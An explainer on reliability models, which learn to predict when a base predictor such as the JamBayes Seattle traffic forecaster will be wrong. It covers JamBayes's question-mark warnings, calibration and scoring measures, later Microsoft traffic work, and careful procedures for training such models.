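# Reliability models: learning to predict when a predictor will be wrong, and telling its users

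## What is a reliability model?

A reliability model is a machine-learned model that predicts the errors of another model, called the base predictor. The base predictor might produce traffic forecasts or diagnoses, for example. The reliability model learns from a record of when the base predictor's past outputs were right and wrong, and estimates the probability that the next output is wrong under current circumstances. A system can show users this estimate as a warning, or use it to hold doubtful outputs for a person to check.

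A commuter reads on a phone that the jam ahead will clear in 30 minutes. The service's forecasts for this stretch of road are accurate to within 15 minutes 75% of the time, a rate that Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues measured for jams clearing at one Seattle bottleneck with their forecasting service, JamBayes (*Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise*, 2012). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 past forecasts were made on ordinary afternoons and 68 of those (85%) were right, while the other 20 were made within an hour of an accident and only 7 of those (35%) were right. The overall rate is 75%, but neither group has that rate. A commuter who can see ambulance lights ahead should trust the forecast much less than the average suggests, and everyone else should trust it somewhat more.

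The commuter could also divide the record by rain, day of the week or football matches instead of accidents, and each would give a different percentage. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses the same difficulty with the chance that a man called Sam will die within twelve months. An insurer can look up the death rate among people who match Sam on age, sex and smoking, but the rate changes with the choice of characteristics, and as more are added, the group shrinks until only Sam is left. Statisticians call this the problem of the reference class. It means that "the chance that this forecast is wrong" has no definite value until somebody specifies what information the chance depends on.

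### Definitions and the formula

Let $f$ be the base predictor, $x$ its input, $f(x)$ its prediction and $y$ the actual outcome. The designer sets a rule in advance for whether a prediction counts as right (a hit) or wrong (a miss). For numeric predictions, the rule needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest error that still counts as a hit. With a tolerance of 15 minutes, a forecast that a traffic jam will clear in 30 minutes is a hit if the jam clears after 42 minutes and a miss if it clears after 50. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, notes that the tolerance is usually zero when the prediction is a category, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

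The quantity that a reliability model estimates is the probability of a miss given $z$, where $z$ stands for whatever the system has to hand when it makes the prediction. For numeric outputs,

$$r(z) = P\big(\,|y - f(x)| > \varepsilon \;\big|\; z\,\big),$$

and for categories,

$$r(z) = P\big(\,f(x) \neq y \;\big|\; z\,\big).$$

In the commuter's case, $r$ is 0.15 on an ordinary afternoon and 0.65 after an accident. If $z$ is empty, $r$ is the overall miss rate, 0.25, which is also the average of $r(z)$ over all situations: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.25.

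$z$ can include more than the base predictor's own input. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) classifies second models by how much information they receive. The first kind receives only the prediction, the second also receives the input features, and the third also receives another representation of the case, taken from either inside or outside the base predictor. In the paper's example of outside information, a hospital uses an X-ray classifier built elsewhere and has the patient's medical history, which the classifier never received. Two patients can then have identical inputs and predictions but different values of $r(z)$. The same would be true on the road if the base predictor used only speed sensors and the service received accident reports through another channel.

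We can't observe $r(z)$ directly, only whether each prediction was a hit or a miss, so the reliability model has to learn an estimate, $\hat r(z)$, from many such results. It trains on a tagged case library, a store of past predictions in which each entry holds the information available at the time and a label, hit or miss. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) does this with neural networks. It runs the base predictor on held-out examples, labels each prediction 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and trains a second network on the labels. For numeric outputs, it proposes using the size of the error, $|y - f(x)|$, as the label, which is a slightly different target from hit or miss. Suppose one forecaster is always 12 minutes off, and another is exact four times in five and an hour off the fifth time. Both have an average error of 12 minutes, but with a 15-minute tolerance the first never misses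 and the second misses 20% of the time.

Research communities use different names for the second model. Totakura and Chakraborty call it a meta-model. Gollakota and colleagues call it a loss predictor, where "loss" is any numerical penalty for error. If the penalty is one for a wrong prediction and zero for a correct one, the expected loss is exactly $r(z)$. Hendrickx and colleagues call it a rejector because, in their setting, it decides whether the system gives an answer.

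The user receives competency information, which is any information a system gives people about how far they can trust it in the present situation. It might be a percentage or a flag, which is a visible warning on a single prediction (JamBayes uses a question mark).

A high $r(z)$ does not supply the right answer. If the risk is 65%, the commuter can infer that the jam will probably not clear within 15 minutes of the forecast time, but not whether it will clear earlier or later. Yes-or-no predictions are an exception, because when the risk of a miss is above one half, the opposite answer is more likely to be right. $r(z)$ also doesn't show why the risk is high. The outcome may be nearly random, so that no model could predict it well, or it may be quite predictable but poorly modeled by the base predictor. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) separates these causes by training a second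 model to estimate the total expected error, then subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable part. An engineer needs this separation to decide where to collect more data, but a commuter can decide when to leave the office without it.

### Three sources of doubt

People often judge how far to trust a prediction by the base predictor's own stated probability. A classifier that gives 90% to "pneumonia" implies a 10% chance of a miss. Similarly, a numeric forecast of 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 10 implies about a 13% chance of being more than 15 minutes off, if the errors follow a bell curve. This implied error is the base predictor's self-estimate. It takes no extra work to obtain, but it comes from the same model as the prediction, so that model's mistakes about the world can distort both.

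Disagreement among predictors is another kind of evidence. An engineer trains several models for the same task and treats a wide spread in their answers as a sign that the prediction may be wrong. Lahlou and colleagues explain that this spread reflects the uncertainty that comes from limited data, when different models fit the data equally well. It does not reflect an error that all the models share because none of them can represent the true pattern. For example, five traffic models might forecast 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 minutes for a jam that lasts 70 if none of them can account for a closed lane.

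A separately learned model of past errors can detect that shared mistake if the mistake has happened before. If jams with a closed lane have repeatedly lasted longer than forecast, the tagged case library contains that pattern, regardless of what probabilities the forecasters stated or how closely they agreed. However, someone has to collect the outcomes, and the library offers no direct guidance on situations it doesn't contain.

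The stated probability and the spread are both available when the prediction is made, so a reliability model can include both in $z$. Lahlou and colleagues, for example, give their error predictor an estimate of the base model's variance as one input. A model that uses only the stated probability still counts as a reliability model, but it can only correct that probability based on past outcomes.

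### Measures of quality

Three reliability models for the invented record of a hundred forecasts are enough to show how the usual measures work. The constant model assigns a 25% risk to every forecast. The matched model assigns the true rates, 15% on ordinary afternoons and 65% after an accident. The exaggerated model assigns 10% and 80%.

Marginal accuracy is the base predictor's overall share of hits, here 75%. A reliability model that predicts a hit for every forecast would also score 75%, so this is the baseline to beat. If the matched model predicts a miss whenever the risk it estimates exceeds one half, it correctly predicts 68 ordinary hits and 13 post-accident misses out of every 100 forecasts, for an accuracy of 81%.

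Beating that baseline is a cruder test than it looks. Suppose half of all forecasts carried a 5% risk of being wrong and the other half 45%. The overall hit rate would again be 75%. Because every forecast would still be more likely right than wrong, a perfect reliability model would call them all hits and also score 75%. Yet half the forecasts would be nine times as risky as the rest, and a commuter would surely want to know which half today's forecast belongs to.

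Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the standard example, used in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), it rains on 60% of the days with a forecast 60% chance of rain. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from calibration. To compute it, we group predictions by stated risk, find the gap between stated risk and actual miss rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The exaggerated model is 5 points off on 80% of forecasts and 15 points off on the other 20%, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07.

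The matched model and the constant model both have an ECE of zero. The constant model's figure matches the overall miss rate of 25%, but it is wrong both for ordinary afternoons and for afternoons with an accident. Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor which always outputs the average is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about individual cases. They also show that a tiny change in a model's figures can cause a large change in ECE. If a model assigns 50% to two equally common situations, one that always ends in a hit and one that always ends in a miss, its ECE is zero. Moving each figure slightly toward its true rate, to 49.9% and 50.1%, raises the ECE to 0.499, because each figure now applies to a group whose true rate is 0 or 100%. In practice, researchers sort predictions into bins of similar risk, so the result can depend on the number of bins.

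The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the result, counting a miss as 1 and a hit as 0. Lower is better. A stated risk of 65% costs $(0.65-1)^2 = 0.1225$ if the forecast misses and $(0.65-0)^2 = 0.4225$ if it hits; over the whole record the matched model averages 0.1475 and the constant model 0.1875. A derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows where such differences come from. Sort the predictions into groups by stated risk, and write $s_g$ for the share of predictions in group $g$, $\hat r_g$ for the risk stated there, $r_g$ for the group's actual miss rate and $\bar r$ for the overall miss rate. Then

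$$\text{Brier} = \bar r(1-\bar r) \;+\; \sum_g s_g (\hat r_g - r_g)^2 \;-\; \sum_g s_g (r_g - \bar r)^2.$$

The first term is the same for every reliability model on the same record, here 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The added sum penalizes miscalibration. The subtracted sum, called resolution, rewards separating risky situations from safe ones. Resolution is zero for the constant model, whose score stays at 0.1875, and 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04 for the matched model.

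AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen miss has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen hit, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 means the score is uninformative (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*). The record has 25 misses and 75 hits, so there are 1,875 pairs of a miss and a hit. The matched model gives the miss a higher score in 884 pairs and the same score in 907, so its AUROC is (884 + 453.5) / 1,875, or 0.71. The exaggerated model has the same AUROC because stretching the scores doesn't change their order.

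Coverage is the share of predictions that remain after the system flags or withholds the doubtful ones. If the system withholds every forecast to which the matched model assigns a risk above 50%, 80 of the 100 forecasts remain, and 68 of those are correct. Coverage falls from 100% to 80%, and accuracy on the remaining forecasts rises from 75% to 85%. Neither figure means much alone, because a system can usually raise its accuracy by answering less often. If it answers nothing, its error rate is undefined, and *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports it that way, never as zero.

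| Reliability model | Correct hit/miss calls | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Coverage at a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (25% always) | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Matched (15% and 65%) | 81% | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Exaggerated (10% and 80%) | 81% | 0.07 | 0.1540 | 0.71 | 80% |

ECE ranks the constant model joint best and the exaggerated model last, even though the exaggerated model is more useful to travellers. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue on general grounds in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that calibration measures should play no part in judging how good a set of probabilities is. They recommend Brier-type scores instead, with calibration kept as a diagnostic tool during development. For example, an engineer who notices that the exaggerated model is miscalibrated can relabel 10% as 15% and 80% as 65%, which turns it into the matched model. Relabelling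 can't improve the constant model. A display that shows the risk as a percentage needs this correction, but a warning flag works just as well without it, as long as the cut-off falls between the two scores.

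## How did the JamBayes traffic service predict its own misses?

JamBayes forecast how long traffic jams in Seattle would last, and used reliability models to decide which forecasts should carry a question mark. Eric Horvitz, Johnson Apacible and Raman Sarin built it at Microsoft Research with Lin Liao of the University of Washington. They presented the work at a conference in Edinburgh in July 2005, though the online copy of their paper is dated 2012. By the time of the conference, more than 2,500 people at Microsoft were using the service.

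Users saw JamBayes's forecasts in Smartphlow, a map application for smartphones with a companion program for desktop computers. Smartphlow colored each stretch of highway green, yellow, red or black as traffic slowed from free flow to a crawl. Its users were often driving, so the designers wanted a display people could read at a glance. A small clock face next to each trouble spot showed the forecast, and any warning about the forecast had to fit on that icon too. The clock filled with red in proportion to the time until a jam would clear, or with green in proportion to the time until an open road would jam. A completely red clock meant an hour or more.

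### The base predictor

The team modeled a limited number of notorious trouble spots instead of simulating cars on every road, reasoning that Seattle commuters worry mostly about those places and that the model would have fewer parameters and be easier to explain. To find them, they built a map with a slider for the percentage of the day that a stretch of road is congested. As the slider moves down from 100%, the worst stretches turn black first, in short isolated segments that grow and merge until the whole network is black. Screenshots in a Microsoft patent application, Horvitz, Apacible and Sarin's *Traffic forecasting employing modeling and analysis of probabilistic interdependencies and contextual data* (2006), show nothing black at 50% and some trouble spots at 25%. The team settled on 22 bottlenecks.

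For each bottleneck, the base predictor estimated one of two times. If the road was jammed, it estimated how long the jam would take to clear, and if the road was open, how long it would be until a jam formed.

The team had been recording data for nearly two years. Washington Department of Transportation sensors reported the state of each monitored stretch of road, and the department's operators briefly reported incidents, such as an accident on Interstate 405 with police and fire crews on the scene. The system added the weather, the time and day, holidays, whether schools were in session, and the schedules of large events such as Mariners baseball games. The team also used the sensor readings to summarize how each jam was developing, including the number of blocked cells (the short stretches that the sensors cover), the longest run of adjacent blocked cells, how long ago the first cell became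 blocked, and how fast nearby speeds were changing.

The base predictor was a Bayesian network, a graph of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables whose arrows point to it. A search program chose the arrows by trying many graphs, scoring each on how well it accounted for the recorded cases, and keeping the best it found. In that graph, the weather influenced the clearing and jamming times of several bottlenecks. The team learned one large network for all 22 places to capture how a jam at one affects traffic at another.

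JamBayes stored the distribution for each variable in a decision tree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tree for the clearing time at one bottleneck branches first on whether the jam is more than 20 minutes old, and then on whether operators have reported an accident. If both are true, the tree ends in a bell curve with a mean of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 12 minutes. The same endpoint holds the probability that a clearing time exists, since an open road has no jam to clear. The forecast is 40 minutes, and the standard deviation is the base predictor's own estimate of its error.

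### How often the forecasts were right

The team trained the network on the first three-quarters of 15 months of data and tested its forecasts against the rest. Splitting the data by time is a stricter test than splitting it randomly, which could put minutes from the same jam in both the training and test data.

A forecast counted as a hit if it came within 15 minutes of the actual time. The display gave no detail beyond an hour, so a forecast of an hour or more also counted as a hit whenever the actual time was more than an hour. For example, a forecast of 70 minutes for a jam that lasted three hours was a hit.

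Across the bottlenecks, accuracy ranged from 65% to 87% for jams clearing and from 84% to 98% for jams forming. The table shows six of the 22 bottlenecks, with simple averages over all 22.

| Bottleneck | Time until a jam clears | Time until a jam forms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 93% |
| 4 | 87% | 96% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| 11 | 76% | 93% |
| 12 | 65% | 98% |
| 15 | 80% | 84% |
| Average of all 22 | 77% | 93% |

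The higher figures for jams forming may be largely due to the scoring rule. An open road can stay open for many hours, and "an hour or more" is a correct answer for nearly all of that time. At a bottleneck that jams only in the evening rush, a forecaster that always gave this answer would be right from midnight until mid-afternoon. Horvitz and colleagues don't report how such a forecaster would have scored, so it is hard to tell how much of the 98% at bottleneck 12 reflects skill. They say that accuracy fell when they tried to forecast longer durations in detail.

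Warnings could be more useful for forecasts of when a jam would clear. At bottleneck 12, about one in three of these forecasts was off by more than the tolerance, and a driver could not tell from the overall rate which ones would be.

### Learning from the misses

The reliability models were meant to tell those forecasts apart. The team built a separate one for each bottleneck, in four steps:

1. Run the finished base predictor on a set of test cases, where the actual clearing or jamming time is already on record.
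2. Tag each forecast as a success or a failure, depending on whether it fell within the tolerance.
3. Store the tag together with the observations that the system had when it made the forecast.
4. Learn a model that predicts the tag from the observations.

On a rainy afternoon, for example, a jam at bottleneck 11 might be 25 minutes old and cover 60% of the cells. If the base predictor forecasts another 30 minutes but the jam takes 52 minutes to clear, the forecast is 22 minutes off, and the system tags the case "failure". The entry in the tagged case library includes that tag along with the rain, the hour, the jam's age and extent, and everything else the system could observe. With enough entries, the reliability model can learn whether jams like this one tend to produce misses.

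The entry only needs to record that the forecast missed, not that the jam lasted longer than forecast. Horvitz and colleagues expected the reliability model's yes-or-no prediction to be easier to get right than the base predictor's forecast in minutes.

The results they reported agreed with that expectation. For most bottlenecks, the reliability models' accuracy in predicting misses exceeded the base predictor's marginal accuracy. At bottleneck 1, for example, this means the model correctly sorted more than 75% of clearing forecasts into hits and misses, which is possible only if it found some situations in which a miss was more likely than a hit.

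The reliability models were also typically simpler than the base predictor. The paper shows two of them, for the duration of jams at bottlenecks 1 and 11. Both depend on a few variables, such as how long jams at relevant bottlenecks had lasted and what percentage of their cells was blocked. The base predictor's data already contained this kind of information, so the two models apparently succeeded more by using it differently than by adding new evidence.

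The models may have picked out jams that no forecaster could time well, or jams that the base predictor had fitted badly. The team wrote that improving the base predictor was the critical goal, and that early studies suggested boosting could help. Boosting gives extra weight to cases that an earlier model got wrong.

Horvitz and colleagues write that the reliability models used all the observations available to the system, but they don't specify whether those included the base predictor's own standard deviation. So we can't tell whether the reliability models learned when that standard deviation was unreliable or worked without it.

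### When a question mark appeared

The reliability models ran on the JamBayes server alongside the base predictor. A question mark appeared on the clock only if two conditions held. The reliability models had to have proved accurate overall in earlier testing, and the accuracy they predicted for the present situation had to be below a threshold. Applied to a single bottleneck $b$, the rule can be written as

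$$\text{show "?"} \iff A_b \ge a \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\hat r_b(z) < \tau,$$

where $A_b$ is the tested accuracy of the reliability model, $a$ is the lowest accuracy the designers will accept, $\hat r_b(z)$ is the estimated risk of a miss given the current observations, and $\tau$ is the reliability threshold. The designers can check $A_b$ in advance, but $\hat r_b(z)$ changes with the traffic.

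The check on $A_b$ protects users from bad warnings. An inaccurate reliability model would put question marks on good forecasts and leave poor ones unmarked, and drivers who noticed would probably learn to ignore the mark. The patent application also describes testing the models of accuracy first and annotating the forecasts only if those models prove accurate.

However, this protection makes an unmarked clock ambiguous. Either a good reliability model predicts that the forecast will be right, or the designers switched the warning off because they had no good model. A driver who learned to trust unmarked forecasts at one bottleneck could be misled at another where question marks never appear. A different symbol for "no reliability estimate available" would have removed the ambiguity, but it would have added another mark to a very small icon.

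The choice of $\tau$ also affects how useful the question mark is. The invented service's forecasts are right 85% of the time on ordinary afternoons and 35% of the time after an accident. If $\tau$ is 50%, only the forecasts made after an accident get a question mark. If $\tau$ is 90%, every forecast gets one, so users can't tell from the mark which forecasts are less reliable.

Horvitz and colleagues saw the question mark as an example of a general approach to systems that are useful but sometimes wrong. Such a system can learn when it tends to fail and show this with a simple visual sign, so that people can judge when to trust it. The patent application extends the idea beyond traffic and human users. A robot, for instance, could use a forecast of its own incompetence to choose another path. In a later keynote paper, *Machine Learning, Reasoning, and Intelligence in Daily Life*, Horvitz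 states the aim as helping people build confidence in automated systems "or appropriate distrust", and notes that researchers had done little work on how laypeople understand systems that learn.

### Tick marks and exclamation points

The same clock could carry two other marks, and a user had to know what each one meant.

Tick marks on either side of the forecast showed the base predictor's standard deviation. For a forecast of 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 12, the ticks would be at 28 and 52 minutes. If the bell curve is right, the jam clears between them about two times in three. The ticks show the base predictor's own estimate of its uncertainty, while the question mark is based on the record of past misses, so a question mark can appear on a clock whose ticks are close together. That combination would be especially informative because it means that forecasts that look precise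 have often missed in similar situations. The paper doesn't report how often it occurred.

An exclamation point marked traffic that would surprise an ordinary commuter. To approximate what commuters expect, the team used simple statistics on how often each bottleneck is jammed in each 15-minute period of each day of the week, taking account of weather and holidays. The icon got an exclamation point if the current state of the road had a probability of 10% or less by these statistics. The paper's examples include a jam early on a Sunday afternoon that was forecast to last another 40 minutes and a stretch of highway that was wide open at rush hour.

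How surprising a jam is can vary separately from how reliably its end can be predicted. A Sunday jam after a baseball game might surprise a commuter who doesn't follow baseball, yet be easy to time because similar crowds have left similar games before. It calls for an exclamation point to mark the surprise. A Tuesday rush-hour jam surprises nobody, but its end may be very hard to predict, so it calls for a question mark to mark the unreliable prediction.

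The team also trained models to forecast surprises half an hour ahead, by a procedure much like the one for misses. They stored each surprising event with the observations from at least 30 minutes earlier, and trained the models to predict the event from those observations. According to one model, when an accident occurred at bottleneck 15, on Interstate 5, at certain times of day, there was a 50% probability of surprisingly low traffic flow 30 minutes later at bottleneck 4, across Lake Washington. Users could define their commute as a set of bottlenecks and ask for an alert when a surprise was likely on that route.

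Horvitz and colleagues tested these surprise forecasts in more detail than the reliability models. Surprises are rare, so a model that never predicts one has very high accuracy. Instead of relying on accuracy, they plotted missed surprises against false alarms for all 22 bottlenecks, leaving out times when a bottleneck was already in a surprising state. If users accepted missing about half of the surprises, the false-positive rate fell to about 5% at many bottlenecks.

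At that rate, if a surprise followed 50 of every 1,000 ordinary moments, the model would predict 25 of the surprises and raise about 48 false alarms in the other 950 moments, so only about one alert in three would be correct. The alerts could still be useful to a commuter who only has to glance at a phone before leaving the office.

The same problem arises wherever forecast misses are rare. At bottleneck 12, a reliability model that never predicted a miss would be right about 98% of the time on forecasts of a jam forming. For the reliability models, the paper gives only the comparison with marginal accuracy. Curves like those for surprises would have shown how many misses the question marks flagged and how many good forecasts they flagged by mistake.

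### Missing evidence

The paper has a table of the base predictor's accuracy at every bottleneck, but none for the reliability models. "Most bottlenecks" could therefore mean anywhere from 12 to 21 of the 22, and the improvement over marginal accuracy could be one percentage point or fifteen. The paper also doesn't state the threshold for showing a question mark, how accurate a reliability model had to be before its warnings went live, or how often users saw a question mark.

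The paper also doesn't describe any held-out data for testing the reliability models. These models learned from the base predictor's results on a test set, so a fair evaluation would have needed further results that they had not learned from. If the team scored the models on the cases they had learned from, the reported gains are too optimistic. Even with a proper split, some of the 22 models could pass an accuracy check by luck, especially where the library contains few misses. The patent application describes testing the models of accuracy before using them, but gives no figures or details of the test.

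There is even less evidence about how the warnings affected users. Horvitz and colleagues report that informal feedback on the question marks was positive, but they ran no controlled comparison of people with and without them. We therefore don't know whether drivers noticed the marks, changed their plans because of them, or came to trust unmarked forecasts too much. JamBayes shows that a team could learn reliability models from ordinary operating data and run them in a service with thousands of users, but it provides much weaker evidence of how well the warnings worked.

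### After 2005

Microsoft (2005) announced in April, before the Edinburgh conference, that it had licensed traffic technology from its research division to INRIX, a startup in Kirkland, Washington. Horvitz identifies the technology as JamBayes in *On Bringing JamBayes to the World*, and a release on INRIX's site describes the license as exclusive. That December, MIT Technology Review's *Traffic Avoidance* (2005) reported that about 3,000 drivers around Seattle were using a prototype on their phones that showed how long it would be until roads cleared or jammed. INRIX (2007) later announced that Microsoft would have the right to use INRIX's real-time and predictive traffic data.

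It is less clear what happened to the question mark. Microsoft Research's history of the project, *Machine Learning and Intelligence for Sensing, Inferring, and Forecasting Traffic Flows*, describes the tick marks and the surprise alerts, and notes that Technology Review honored the surprise work in 2008. It does not mention the reliability models or their warning.

Microsoft's next traffic system, Clearflow, extended the forecasts from highway bottlenecks to ordinary streets. Traffic-sensitive directions often sent drivers off a jammed highway onto side streets as if those were always clear, and Clearflow's developers wanted to avoid this. The system learned from GPS data that volunteers, buses and paratransit vehicles had collected over more than five years. According to Microsoft Research, it eventually covered more than 60 million road segments and provided directions for 72 North American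 cities in Microsoft's Bing maps.

Clearflow's main job was to estimate average speeds for choosing a route. Later work at Microsoft turned to the uncertainty of the travel time itself. Woodard, Nogin and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting travel time reliability using mobile phone GPS data*, introduced a method called TRIP that predicts a whole probability distribution for the duration of a trip. "Reliability" in their title means how consistent travel times are, which is different from the probability that a forecast is a miss. Their model of the time that trip $i$ spends on road segment $k$ is

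$$T_{i,k} = \frac{d_{i,k}}{E_i\,S_{i,k}}.$$

Here $d_{i,k}$ is the distance, $S_{i,k}$ is the speed under local conditions, and $E_i$ is a factor that applies to the entire trip. A driver who goes 10% faster than usual on every segment has an $E_i$ of 1.1. The model also gives each segment a congested or uncongested state, which depends on the state of the segment before it. To make a forecast, the method simulates the trip 1,000 times and computes a range from the results.

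The trip-wide factor and the linked states matter because delays on a trip tend to come together. Suppose a trip has ten segments that each take one minute on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 minutes. If the delays are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the whole trip is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95 minutes. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 3 minutes. A model that wrongly assumes independence will therefore give ranges that are too narrow.

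Woodard and colleagues found this fault when they adapted Clearflow to produce ranges for whole trips, which it was not built to do, by assuming that travel times on different road segments were independent. On 35,190 test trips around Seattle, Clearflow's ranges were meant to contain the actual travel time 95% of the time but did so only 69.8% of the time. TRIP's ranges came close to the intended coverage. The two methods were almost equally accurate when they gave a single travel time, with typical errors of 10.1% for TRIP and 10.4% for Clearflow, so methods that predict an outcome equally well can differ greatly in how well they predict their own error. Microsoft obtained a patent by Woodard, Goldszmidt and colleagues, *Predicting and utilizing variability of travel times in mapping services* (2019).

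TRIP improves the base predictor's self-estimate and has no second model trained on hits and misses. In the version the researchers tested, its ranges depended on the route and on broad periods of the week, such as the weekday evening rush. It did not use live traffic data, which they left for future work, so a driver would get the same range whether or not there had just been an accident ahead. The JamBayes reliability models, by contrast, used the current state of the road, including incident reports, to estimate how reliable each forecast was.

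## How is a reliability model trained?

The JamBayes team trained its reliability models on the tagged results of a test run. Engineers still do this, but they add steps to prevent mistakes that are easy to make without noticing. Two projects show most of these steps. *COVER* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) predicts the errors of a neural network that assigns each 30 seconds of a sleeper's brain recording to one of five stages, such as waking or REM sleep. *PRISM* (Swarup and Hiremath, 2026) does the same for a model that forecasts the winner of a cricket match partway through the second innings.

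### The procedure

1. Collect the base predictor's outputs on cases left out of its training. Its errors on cases it has already fitted are fewer and smaller than the errors users will meet. Song and colleagues left out one sleeper at a time, trained the network on others, and recorded its outputs for the missing person.
2. Fix the rule for a miss before looking at the results. Otherwise a designer could pick whichever tolerance makes the reliability model look best. It helps to store the raw error too, because a later change of tolerance from 15 minutes to 10 then requires only new tags.
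3. Store only what the system had available when it made the prediction. The sample incident report that Horvitz and colleagues print has an entry for 16:23 and gives 16:37 as the time the accident cleared. A forecast made at 16:25 could not have used the clearing time. If the library holds the finished report, the reliability model will learn from that time, do very well in tests and fail on the road. Swarup and Hiremath exclude later deliveries and final scores for the same reason.
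4. Fit the second model. A small one is often enough, since misses tend to be scarce and a large model could memorize them. Song and colleagues use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its 37 inputs describe the outputs of the sleep network and of a second, simpler classifier.
5. Calibrate the scores on cases kept out of the fitting. Platt scaling, which Song and colleagues use, converts a raw score $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to match the observed misses. Without this step, a stated risk of 30% might correspond to a real one of 15%.
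6. Choose the cut-off for a flag on further cases, then freeze it. The cut-off that works best on any one set of cases owes something to luck. In the sleep study, four people who had played no part in the fitting supplied the data for this choice.
7. Test the frozen system on later data. Swarup and Hiremath trained on cricket seasons up to 2023, chose thresholds on 2024, and tested on 2025 and 2026. They also kept each match whole, because every moment of a match shares the same final result. Song and colleagues tested on a person absent from all the earlier steps, and repeated the procedure until each of their 20 subjects had filled that role.

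Grouping related cases matters in other fields too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains a second model to predict whether a language model's solution is right, and keeps all attempts at the same problem on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a reliability model could score well by recognizing the problem.

Song and colleagues wanted to keep as many of the sleep network's labels as possible while at most 5% of the kept labels were wrong. They could keep 31.5% of the average person's labels when they ranked them by the network's top probability, and 48.8% when they used the learned score. When each method kept 20,639 labels, ranking by top probability left 1,467 errors and ranking by the learned score left 867. A version of the learned score that used only the sleep network's outputs left 1,198 errors, so more than half of the improvement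 came from adding the second classifier. The evidence comes from one group of 20 people, and the team has not yet tested the frozen system on anyone else.

### A small case library

The invented library below holds eight forecasts of when a jam will clear at one bottleneck, with a tolerance of 15 minutes. The reliability model may use only the first four columns as inputs, because the others became known only after the jam cleared.

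| Accident reported | Jam's age (min) | Rain | Forecast (min) | Actual (min) | Error (min) | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | No | 15 | 22 | 7 | Hit |
| Yes | 15 | Yes | 20 | 52 | 32 | Miss |
| No | 20 | Yes | 25 | 14 | 11 | Hit |
| Yes | 50 | No | 30 | 36 | 6 | Hit |
| Yes | 25 | No | 45 | 63 | 18 | Miss |
| No | 40 | No | 30 | 27 | 3 | Hit |
| No | 12 | Yes | 40 | 54 | 14 | Hit |
| Yes | 10 | Yes | 35 | 60 | 25 | Miss |

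A decision-tree program tries every yes-or-no question it can form from the inputs and keeps the one that best separates hits from misses. Here that question is whether operators have reported an accident. Three of the four forecasts with an accident missed, compared with none of the four without one. The program then splits the four accident cases by the jam's age, at about 37 minutes, which is halfway between the age of the oldest jam with a missed forecast and that of the only jam with a hit. The finished tree doesn't use the rain input, and it predicts a miss if there has been an accident and the jam is younger than about 37 minutes.

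The tree sorts all eight cases correctly, but eight cases are too few for this to mean much. The raw risks at its endpoints are 0% without an accident, 100% for a young jam with an accident, and 0% for an old jam with an accident, the last based on a single jam. A common remedy is to add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each endpoint. The risks then become 1/6 (17%), 4/5 (80%) and 1/3 (33%), and the endpoint with the least evidence changes the most.

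### Why errors on the training data mislead

A large neural network can come close to memorizing its training data. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. It labelled 95.56% of its training images correctly but only 65.96% of images held out from training, so its error rate was nearly eight times higher on the held-out images. A reliability model trained only on the training images would underestimate the risk of error by the same factor. It would probably also learn to predict the wrong kinds of error, since the errors that remain after training are likely to include odd or mislabelled pictures that the network could not fit.

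Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, adapts a classical result that gives the size of this distortion for numeric predictions. Let $y$ be an outcome in the training data, $c$ the trained model's prediction for that case, and $y'$ a new outcome under the same conditions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y'-c)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(y-c)^2\big]=2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,c).$$

The covariance on the right measures how closely the prediction follows the particular outcome in the training data. Suppose jams under identical conditions vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and a network has memorized one that lasted 43 minutes, so its error on that jam is zero. The covariance is 100, so the network's average squared error on new jams is 200, or a typical error of about 14 minutes. If durations follow a bell curve, 29% of new jams will fall outside the 15-minute tolerance, even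 though the network had no misses on the training data.

The covariance is zero if the outcome played no part in producing the prediction. Holding out some data achieves this but leaves less for training the base predictor. Out-of-fold labelling avoids this trade-off. An engineer divides the training data into, say, five parts and trains five versions of the base predictor, leaving a different part out each time. Each version then makes predictions for the part it wasn't trained on. With 10,000 cases, this yields 10,000 usable labels, compared with 2,000 from holding out a fifth of the data.

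Regier tested the idea by learning the distribution of a model's errors on simulated problems. With conventional training, the actual squared errors were up to 1.51 times as large as the predicted variance. With out-of-fold errors, the ratio stayed within a few percent of 1 in every case except one, where it was 1.15.

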